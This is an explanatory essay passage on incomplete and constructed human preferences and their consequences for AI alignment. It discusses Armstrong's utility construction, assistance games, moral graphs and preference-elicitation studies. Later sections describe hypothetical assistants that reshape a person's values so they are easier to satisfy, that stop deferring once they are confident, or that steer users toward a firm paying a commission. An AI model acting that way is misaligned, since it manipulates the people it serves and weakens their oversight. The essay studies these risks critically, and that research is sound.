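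The difficulty gets worse if people construct some of their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns a person who has a reward function that observers can't identify. On Monday, the graduate may have no complete ranking to identify. An observer with the right assumptions would then infer a range of reward functions, and if he picked one, he would be making her decision for her.

Errors also become harder to define. If she already valued teaching more, signing with the law firm because a recruiter flattered her was a mistake. But if she had no preference, the flattery may have helped form one, and the observer must decide which ways of forming a preference are acceptable. Theories of ideal reflection face the same problem in specifying the conditions for reflection.

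### Building a utility function from partial preferences

Armstrong responded to this result by proposing to use people's thoughts as well as their behaviour. He starts with partial preferences. A partial preference is a judgement, within someone's mental model of a situation, that one thing is better than another in a single respect, such as "I wish I were rich rather than poor". He counts these judgements as preferences by definition, which is his normative assumption. He would then build a utility function in five steps.

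1. Identify the partial preferences a person has at about a given time, including those that a short hypothetical question would bring to mind. The questions should not put her in an unusual state, and the system asking them should gain nothing by influencing her.
2. Group similar partial preferences and extend each group to cover every possible situation. A fear of being mugged might become a general dislike of violence and theft.
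3. Give each preference a weight that reflects how strongly she holds it, with less weight for judgements about extreme situations.
4. Combine the preferences, mostly by adding them up, so that conflicts turn into compromises.
5. Let her preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous, raise or lower the weights. Some of these can also change the method of combination.

One objection is that the builder's choices decide the outcome. Armstrong would add up most preferences, but for those about a person's identity he considered a rule that depends mainly on the lowest score. Suppose the graduate cares equally about meaning and pay. Teaching (T+) scores 8 for meaning and 4.5 for pay, and law (L) scores 4 and 9. From these same answers, a builder who averages the scores would rank law first, by 6.5 to 6.25, while one who goes by the lowest score would rank teaching first,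 by 4.5 to 4.

Armstrong accepts that the method contains arbitrary choices. He wants an adequate utility function rather than a uniquely correct one, and he expects a person's strong fears about bad outcomes to steer the result away from them. This is a good answer for the graduate's choice between two jobs, since her preferences allow either. It is less reassuring for choices far from ordinary life, where small differences in method could matter more. The graduate's views about the method can correct it, but the builder's initial rule determines how much those views count.

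The second step is also demanding. A person who values conscious happiness can't rank all possible worlds by it without knowing which physical systems are conscious. She would have to do some philosophy first, and might end up with a different idea of what she valued. Armstrong deliberately keeps his questions short, because a questioner could use a long chain of reasoning to manipulate the person answering. But this also excludes the week of thought in which the graduate might settle her preference for herself. He grants that even a short question will sometimes create a preference instead of revealing one.

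He wants a single utility function mainly because he expects other kinds of preferences to be unstable in agents that can modify themselves. The replies to the money pump argument weaken that reason, since an agent that plans ahead can keep its preferences incomplete without losing anything by its own standards.

### When a gap looks like an error

Another approach is to let the assistant stay uncertain and ask. Researchers study this with assistance games, in which a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences but must learn them from her choices. The robot can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then approves or stops the action.

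*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that if a person never errs and a robot is uncertain about her utilities, deferring to her is always optimal, because she can stop the robot from making a mistake. It also proves that deferring is never optimal if she sometimes errs at random and the robot is certain about her utilities, because her decision could only make things worse. In 1,000 simulated games, a robot that learned only a single best estimate of the person's utilities never deferred.

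If the graduate has no settled preference between teaching and law, an assistant that assumes her preferences are complete will mistake her varying answers for errors. The more errors it attributes to her, the less reason it has to defer to her. If it uses one error rate for all her decisions, it will also trust her less on matters where her preferences are clear. This is the main reason the paper gives for building assistants that can represent incomplete preferences.

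That would remove a bad reason for overruling her, but would not by itself give the assistant a reason to ask. If her preferences allow either job, an assistant that accepts the law job on her behalf has not acted against any preference she has between them. Most people would still think it had done something wrong. Perhaps she also prefers to make such decisions herself, or perhaps a good assistant should leave them to her whether or not she has thought about it.

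### Roles instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour an account of the second kind. They argue that preferences should not be the basic target of alignment, because people construct preferences from values and reasons. A system that learns only the preferences has little basis for handling a new situation that requires a different trade-off. If the graduate chose law because of her debts, a system could not infer from that choice alone that she might choose teaching once she had paid them off.

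Preferences also change, and sometimes neither the old ones nor the new ones are better informed. A system that serves a person's current preferences may have an incentive to shift them towards ones that are easier to satisfy. To prevent this, its designers have to decide which changes are legitimate, and the person's preferences at any one time may not settle that.

They propose aligning each AI system with standards that suit its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. The standard for a general assistant would be the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant does not presume to know what someone prefers, and when her options are incomparable it does not pretend that one is better. It helps her make an informed choice and leaves the decision to her. It also respects other people's values, so it might refuse to help her harm someone.

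RLHF already learns partly from people's judgments about a standard. The people who compare responses are usually assessing how well a response follows instructions or avoids harm, not saying what they want for themselves. On this view, it is a mistake to describe the reward model as an estimate of anybody's "true reward function".

This seems right about what the comparisons measure, but the difficulty can return when people judge the standard. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. People may also be undecided about which matters more. Still, open negotiation has an advantage over a fitted reward model, because people who set a standard know they are making a decision and can argue about it, whereas a reward model can fill a gap without anyone noticing.

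How to combine many people's comparisons is also a choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that RLHF with many raters amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores options by their positions in voters' rankings. They think other rules may sometimes be fairer, such as one that gives people more say about content that would harm them.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that researchers rarely discuss such choices. They read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% relied on some form of utility maximisation. They trace these habits to economics and argue that the field has adopted a theory of value without defending it.

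The percentages probably overstate how common the habits are in alignment research as a whole. Smart and colleagues found the papers they reviewed by searching for work that cited four influential papers, all closely tied to training on human preferences. Some of their categories were also hard to apply. Two readers of the same paper agreed only 51% of the time on whether it treated values as fixed or changing, though they agreed 84% of the time on utility maximisation. Using preferences as a stand-in for values is harmless where the two rarely differ, but the review shows that many researchers have not checked whether they do.

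### Where past choices may be enough

Despite all these problems, an AI system may learn what people want at least as well from their choices as from their own descriptions. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) provides evidence of this for lotteries. Its 267 participants each made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Later they made 13 similar choices themselves, and the researchers measured how many of these the model Claude Opus 4.5 could predict.

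| What the model knew about the person | Choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices on easy questions | 68% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two past choices worked as well as the written instructions, provided they came from harder questions. Choices on easy questions reveal less because one lottery is plainly better and most people choose it. Participants seem to have struggled to put their preferences into words. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, against 1,546 for the ones the AI wrote. They were also poor at judging which method suited them. Of those for whom one method worked better, 56% let that method choose for them, which is not reliably more than chance.

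Past choices had a larger advantage over instructions for people whose answers showed more Allais-type conflicts. Each additional conflict was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 points for predictions from instructions, but only 2.6 points for predictions from choices. So people's choices can be informative even when their preferences are inconsistent.

This is good evidence that choices can convey preferences people have trouble stating. But the model did only nine points better with all 13 choices than with none, and it was right on 69% of the hard questions. Some of the choices it got wrong may have been impossible to predict, since people often don't repeat their answers, as Benjamin and colleagues found with their students. Successful prediction also doesn't show that a preference existed beforehand.

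When the models were given both a person's instructions and their past choices, and the two implied different answers, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. An assistant's decision can therefore depend on which company trained it, even when the person has given it the same information.

Lotteries are a favourable case for learning from choices. Everyone prefers more money to less, the questions are similar, and a standard economic model of each person's attitude to risk predicted choices about as well as Claude did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a single score may also be adequate for decisions such as buying groceries, planning travel or solving maths homework. People usually know how to trade quality against cost or time against comfort in these decisions, and a system confined to such tasks can do only limited damage if it learns the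 wrong score.

Inferring preferences from choices is therefore most likely to work when a decision is familiar, its trade-offs recur and a mistake is easy to undo. A developer can check this by asking the same question later, rewording it, allowing the answer "I can't compare these" and adding a small improvement to one option. If the answers stay the same and the improvement breaks every tie, a single score may be enough to represent the person's preferences. An assistant can learn from a traveller's past bookings that she will pay more to avoid a long layover, but not whether she would rather spend her savings on a year abroad or on retraining as a teacher, if she has never weighed one against the other.

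## Helping people form preferences without steering them

When an assistant can't learn someone's preference from her past choices, it could help her form one by asking what matters to her and what she would give up for it. But if the questions help shape her answer, whoever asks them shares responsibility for what she comes to want. Decision analysts and doctors faced this problem long before AI designers did.

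### Architects and archaeologists

Economists often value clean air or an unspoilt lake by asking people how much they would pay for it, a method called contingent valuation. In 1989 a US appeals court ruled that, in cases about what polluters owe, these answers have equal standing with evidence from people's actual behaviour.

Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992) argued in *Valuing Environmental Resources* that people have strong feelings about environmental resources but usually no sum of money in mind. They cite an experiment in which people judged how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society. One group compared each death with a loss of $1 million, and another with a loss of $10,000, yet both gave almost the same multiples. For example, the first group rated a death from alcohol 0.91 times as serious as its loss, and the second rated it 0.89 times as serious, which implies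 costs of about $910,000 and $8,900. Like the people who priced unpleasant noises, they could rank things but had no set rate for converting them into money.

If the sum doesn't exist yet, a survey can only help people work one out. Gregory and colleagues therefore wanted survey designers to act as architects building "a defensible expression of value" rather than archaeologists uncovering what is already there. They illustrated their procedure with a pollutant in Lake Michigan.

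1. The analyst asks experts what the pollutant did, and asks three to ten small groups of affected people why it matters. Dead fish might matter because they spoil the shore, reduce genetic diversity or cost people their jobs. The analyst arranges these concerns in a tree, in which each branch ends in something measurable, such as the number of dead fish per acre of beach.
2. Each group scores every measure from 0 to 100 across its plausible range, and then gives the measures weights.
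3. The analyst adds up the harm and converts it to dollars, using some item whose price and score are both known, such as a fishery's loss of a ton of fish.
4. The analyst varies the scores and weights to see which ones affect the total most, and goes back to the groups about those.

Suppose the total harm comes to 60 units, and a lost ton of fish costs a fishery $2,000 and counts for 0.1 units. Each unit is then worth $20,000, and the damage $1.2 million. If the group had counted the lost ton as 0.05 units and changed little else, the damage would be worth about $2.4 million. For this reason, Gregory and colleagues recommend checking the conversion at several points.

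They accept that "every value elicitation method affects the values being elicited", including theirs. Their defence is that the procedure leaves a record anyone can inspect. This is a good answer to the charge of hidden influence, but the procedure can still put some pressure on people. If someone says that A matters twice as much as B, and B four times as much as C, the analyst checks that she thinks A matters eight times as much as C. She may agree because she has thought about it or because she doesn't want to look confused. When the groups reach different totals, the analyst also asks whether they would accept small changes that bring the totals closer together.

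*Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) proposed a "building code" for measuring such preferences, with a list of possible faults and guidelines for reducing them. It argued that the code should depend on whether the aim is design or prediction. For example, someone forecasting a vote on cleaning up a lake should include voters' anger at the polluter, since it will affect how they vote. A court setting damages may have to exclude that anger, because the law compensates for the harm regardless of who caused it. The two procedures could give the same people different values for the same lake without either being faulty.

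The code has had little testing. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes a small but encouraging trial in which two managers of oyster habitats practised the methods on a familiar decision before using them on the real one. Their weights seemed free of the prominence effect, the tendency to give the more important attribute extra weight when choosing.

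### What a patient consents to

In medicine, the person who asks the questions often also performs the treatment. *Informed Consent and the Construction of Values* (MacLean, 2006) points out that consent is part of what distinguishes life-saving surgery from assault. In shared decision-making, the doctor explains the options and the patient decides, so that the decision reflects the patient's values and not the doctor's.

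According to Slovic, MacLean argued in 1991 that nobody can defend this rationale if patients construct their preferences while the doctor is informing them. People view a treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive it than when they hear how many die, even though the odds are the same. A doctor has to describe the odds somehow, and so may influence the decision without meaning to. MacLean offered no simple rules, but he thought doctors should help patients construct preferences consciously and without dominating them, which takes a longer and more interactive conversation than usual.

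The rationale for consent still seems to hold, at least in part. Consent lets a patient act on the values she has, but it also gives her the authority to decide what those values leave open. If her values don't settle whether she prefers surgery or radiotherapy, her consent can't express a preference, but the decision is still hers. The doctor's duty is then harder to meet, because he must describe the options without settling the question for her.

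Levy (2012), in *Forced to be free?*, argues that biases in reasoning make it harder for patients to pursue their most important goals, and that constraining the consent procedure can therefore increase their autonomy. This is plausible when a bias keeps a patient from pursuing a clear goal, but less so near the end of life, where, according to *Uncharted Terrain* (2014), the circumstances are so new, complex and uncertain that patients can't always make the rational choices that shared decision-making assumes. If a patient has no settled goal, the person who designs the constraint may end up choosing one for them.

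### Asking what a value means

Computer scientists have begun to automate interviews of this kind. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) describes a system that questions a person about a value before learning to judge behaviour by it. In the main example, the value is respect. The person watches clips of a simulated farm with four orchards and four owners, where a blue agent picks apples and can wander into its neighbours' orchards. She says whether the agent behaved respectfully in each clip, and why.

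A language model then guesses which features she is using, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard. It also suggests others she might consider, such as whether the agent helps pick up rubbish. She can accept or reject these, and explain the clips again if she has changed her mind. Next, the system asks her about the clip with the highest uncertainty, defined as 1 − |p − q|, where p and q are the probabilities it assigns to "respectful" and "disrespectful". Finally, a language model given the whole conversation judges new clips on her behalf.

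Blair, Larson and Law tested this on 21 people at the University of Waterloo in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). In a second study, nine people decided what a driverless car should do when it can't avoid harming someone. After the conversation, each person labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers used 20 to test how well different methods predicted that person's labels. The simplest comparison was with a version that used people's explanations and clips chosen the same way, but asked no reflective questions.

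| Method | Correct about respect | Correct about the car |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the reflective questions | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without them | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Small neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The figures for respect are adjusted so that guessing would score 50%. The network trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing because people meant different things by respect. They used 12 features between them. One person considered only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, three others used seven features each, and only two people used the same set. Agreement across the group was 0.34, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

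People agreed somewhat more about the car, with a score of 0.46. Eight of the nine considered how many would be hurt and whether anyone was breaking traffic rules. Here the small networks predicted people's labels much better than the reflective system did, although they needed 30 labels from each person and the system used only six examples. So reflective questions seem most useful when people differ and the system can't ask them about many examples.

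The effect of the questions is less clear. Participants labelled the test scenarios after the conversation, and Blair and colleagues report that the suggested features led five of the 21 people in the first study to rethink what they meant by respect. The system may therefore have predicted the labels better partly because it had influenced them. The version without reflective questions had no record of that influence when predicting the same labels.

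An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by having some people label scenarios before the conversation and by randomly varying which features the system suggests. If people who hear about rubbish come to think that respect requires picking it up, and people who hear about stolen apples don't, the suggestions helped create the definition that the system is supposed to learn.

### Moral graphs and thick values

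Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, think interviewers should ask about values rather than preferences. A preference ordering can record that someone puts her career above her relationships, but not whether she does so from ambition or social pressure. Plain text can be similarly unclear, since a slogan such as "Family Values" may express a considered view about children's welfare or only loyalty to a political side. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models of value, which specify what sort of thing counts as a value and how values can support or improve on one another, but not which values people should hold.

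Their main example is moral graph elicitation, a method that Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman developed. A language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply, such as whether the reply is kind or supportive, because asking which advice they preferred would divide them over abortion. The method counts these criteria as values only if they are not merely means to something else.

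The moral graph connects these values with arrows. An arrow from one value to another records a judgement that the second is wiser in that situation. A value might be wiser because it accounts for something the other leaves out. When honesty conflicts with tact, a broader value such as respect for the listener might explain when each should come first.

When a graduate is choosing between teaching and law, asking what she pays attention to in a job could help her more than asking which job she prefers. If she says she pays attention to whether she would get to know the people she helps, she can apply that to jobs nobody has mentioned yet. She could learn much less about those jobs from her preference for teaching over law.

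But the interview format could also settle her undecided preference for her. Edelman and colleagues say such an interview should exclude merely instrumental concerns, and they give acquiring wealth as an example. An interviewer who therefore set aside her concern about pay would remove most of the case for law before she had weighed anything. If the interviewer gave her the chance, she might answer that being free of debt matters to her for its own sake.

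Edelman and colleagues point out that asking about preferences isn't neutral either. One could ask a person to make endlessly many comparisons, and choosing among them requires some view of what she might value. This is a good reason to prefer an explicit theory of what people value to a hidden one, and to tell people what the theory is so that they can object when it leaves out something they care about. The practical case remains unproven, since Edelman and colleagues say that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

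### When a system can change what it has to satisfy

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warned that a system may shift people's preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. For example, if the graduate cares equally about meaning and pay, the law job is worth 6.5 to her. If she cared only about pay, it would be worth 9, more than any of her jobs could be worth at any other weighting of the two. So a system that maximised her final satisfaction would try to make her care only about pay and then find her a job in law.

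Micah Carroll and his co-workers developed a mathematical model of this problem, the dynamic reward Markov decision process. Standard models treat a person's reward function as fixed, but in this one the system's actions can change both her circumstances and the values by which she will judge them. Kanwal and Tran explain that, within this model, each common training method favours a person's values at a particular moment. Methods that learn from demonstrations favour her early values, RLHF favours her later judgements, and recommender systems favour whatever engages her now.

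The best policy for a person can depend on which of these moments we use. Suppose the graduate has settled on a weight of 0.6 for meaning, and a careers assistant can follow either of two plans.

| Plan | Final weight on meaning | Her job's value at the starting weight | Her job's value at the final weight | The other job's value at the final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help her compare the jobs, after which she teaches | 0.6 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
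| Show her a year of stories about salaries, after which she takes the law job | 0.2 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 4.8 |

The assistant should help her become a teacher if it goes by her starting values. Showing her the stories is the better plan according to her final values, at least if a score of 8.0 at one weight means more satisfaction than 6.4 at another. She will end up preferring the job she has with either plan.

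The conflict can arise without any manipulation. Her present values favour teaching, but if having children and a mortgage would lower her weight on meaning to 0.4, her later values would favour law by 7.0 to 5.6. An assistant that helps her choose a career has to prioritise one set of values, and her preferences don't determine which.

Carroll and his co-workers consider a cautious rule that lets the assistant take an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every reward function in the model. Getting her a raise as a teacher would pass. Introducing her to an honest lawyer might fail if the conversation led her to law when she would otherwise have taught. Kanwal and Tran object that the assistant would often do nothing under a rule this strict.

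### How much such systems influence people

The problem matters partly because these systems can influence people's emotions, politics and choices. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing people's feeds changed the emotions they expressed, although nobody tried to persuade them of anything. When other researchers had people deactivate Facebook before the 2018 US election, those people followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Recommender systems also narrow what people choose over time without making them more satisfied overall.

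These findings concern feeds and recommendations, not conversations, and people's moods or viewing habits can change without their values changing. But conversations averaging 16 minutes led some participants in Blair and colleagues' study to rethink what they meant by respect.

### Constructive alignment

Kanwal and Tran think preventing AI systems from influencing preferences is implausible, so they propose governing that influence. Under their proposal, a system would estimate a person's well-being over time as best it can and try to increase it, subject to five constraints.

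- **Inner coherence:** the system does not create too much conflict between her immediate wants, her goals, her commitments and her values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** looking back at the end, she does not strongly wish that events had taken some other available course.
- **Bounded influence:** her preferences stay close to what they would have been under a baseline policy.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the system does not add to her factual errors about matters that shape her preferences.
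- **Empowerment:** the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it keeps her options open.

The year of salary stories would satisfy reflective endorsement, because by the end the graduate is glad she took the law job. If the stories are true and representative, it might satisfy epistemic integrity too. The constraint most likely to rule it out is bounded influence, which measures the system's influence at time t as

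Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]).

θₜ stands for the person's preferences, π for the system's policy, π₀ for the baseline and d for a distance measure. Each Δ(t) must stay below a ceiling, and the sum of all Δ(t) must stay within a budget. If the graduate's weight on meaning would have stayed at 0.6 and the stories lower it to 0.2, the final distance is 0.4, so a ceiling of 0.1 would rule out the plan.

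The formula has a loophole because it compares average preferences. Suppose the assistant tossed a coin and then pushed the graduate's weight either down to 0.2 or up to 1. Her expected weight would still be 0.6, so the formula would give an influence of zero, even though her weight would move by 0.4 either way. Averaging the distance over the possible outcomes would fix this.

Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They acknowledge that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when someone's existing path reflects addiction or discrimination. It is also a poor baseline for someone with a gap in their preferences. If the assistant says nothing, the graduate may settle on law because the recruiter happened to call first, and there is no obvious reason to protect that outcome from the assistant's influence.

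### Tests of legitimate influence

People who design or use such systems need a way to tell help from steering. An obvious test is whether the person consented to the influence beforehand. This rules out a chatbot that secretly tries to change someone's mind, but it can allow influence on someone whose consent rests on a distorted preference. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2026) considers a person whose society keeps them so badly informed that they think an unproductive life has no value, and who forms a preference about surgery on that basis. The essay holds that we tend to regard consent based on such a preference as less than fully effective. Requiring prior consent is also too strict for ordinary life. The graduate never agreed to let her friend's account of a day in the classroom affect her, and her friend did nothing wrong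 by telling her about it.

A test of later endorsement avoids that problem, but the law firm's month-long course would pass it, since almost everyone who completes the course is glad they did. A more realistic case appears in *Preferences as fairness judgments* (Rogowski and John, 2024), which notes that people in deprived groups may get used to neck or tooth pain and stop expecting treatment for it. If asked, they might say they were content with their care. Honest help can also fail the test. If the graduate takes the teaching job and after two exhausting years wishes she had never spoken to her friend, her regret does not make their conversation manipulative.

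Another test is whether the preference survives counter-arguments, as a deliberated judgement must. This can expose a recruiter who hides facts, but it works less well on the salary stories. Someone could tell the graduate that she had heard only one side, but by then her weight on meaning would be 0.2, and accounts of happy classrooms might no longer move her. Influence that changes what a person cares about can also change which objections she finds convincing. Some preferences that resist argument are legitimate, though. A woman who refuses to hear any case for leaving her sick husband may not have been manipulated into staying.

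A second interviewer with different interests could also ask the questions. If the answer is the same, the first interviewer probably did not create it. But two interviewers may share a bias, and this is a particular risk with language models, since Wang and colleagues found that 20 of them had similar preferences about which questions to answer. Honest interviewers can also fail this test when a gap is multiply resolvable. If the graduate gives an honest teacher one answer and an honest lawyer another, neither has steered her, and her values may have left the question open.

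For gaps of this kind, we can't tell from the preference she ends up with whether the help was legitimate, because her values allow either preference. We have to look at how the helper behaved. A good helper would tell her that there may be no answer to find, give her the considerations on both sides, and be equally ready to accept either answer.

Developers could test an assistant for the last of these by taking people who say they can't choose between two jobs, one of them at a law firm, and randomly assigning them to one of two versions of the assistant. The versions would differ only in whether the company that runs the assistant earns a commission from the law firm. If more people chose the law firm when there was a commission, the assistant would be steering them, even if they had all consented to its advice and later endorsed the result.
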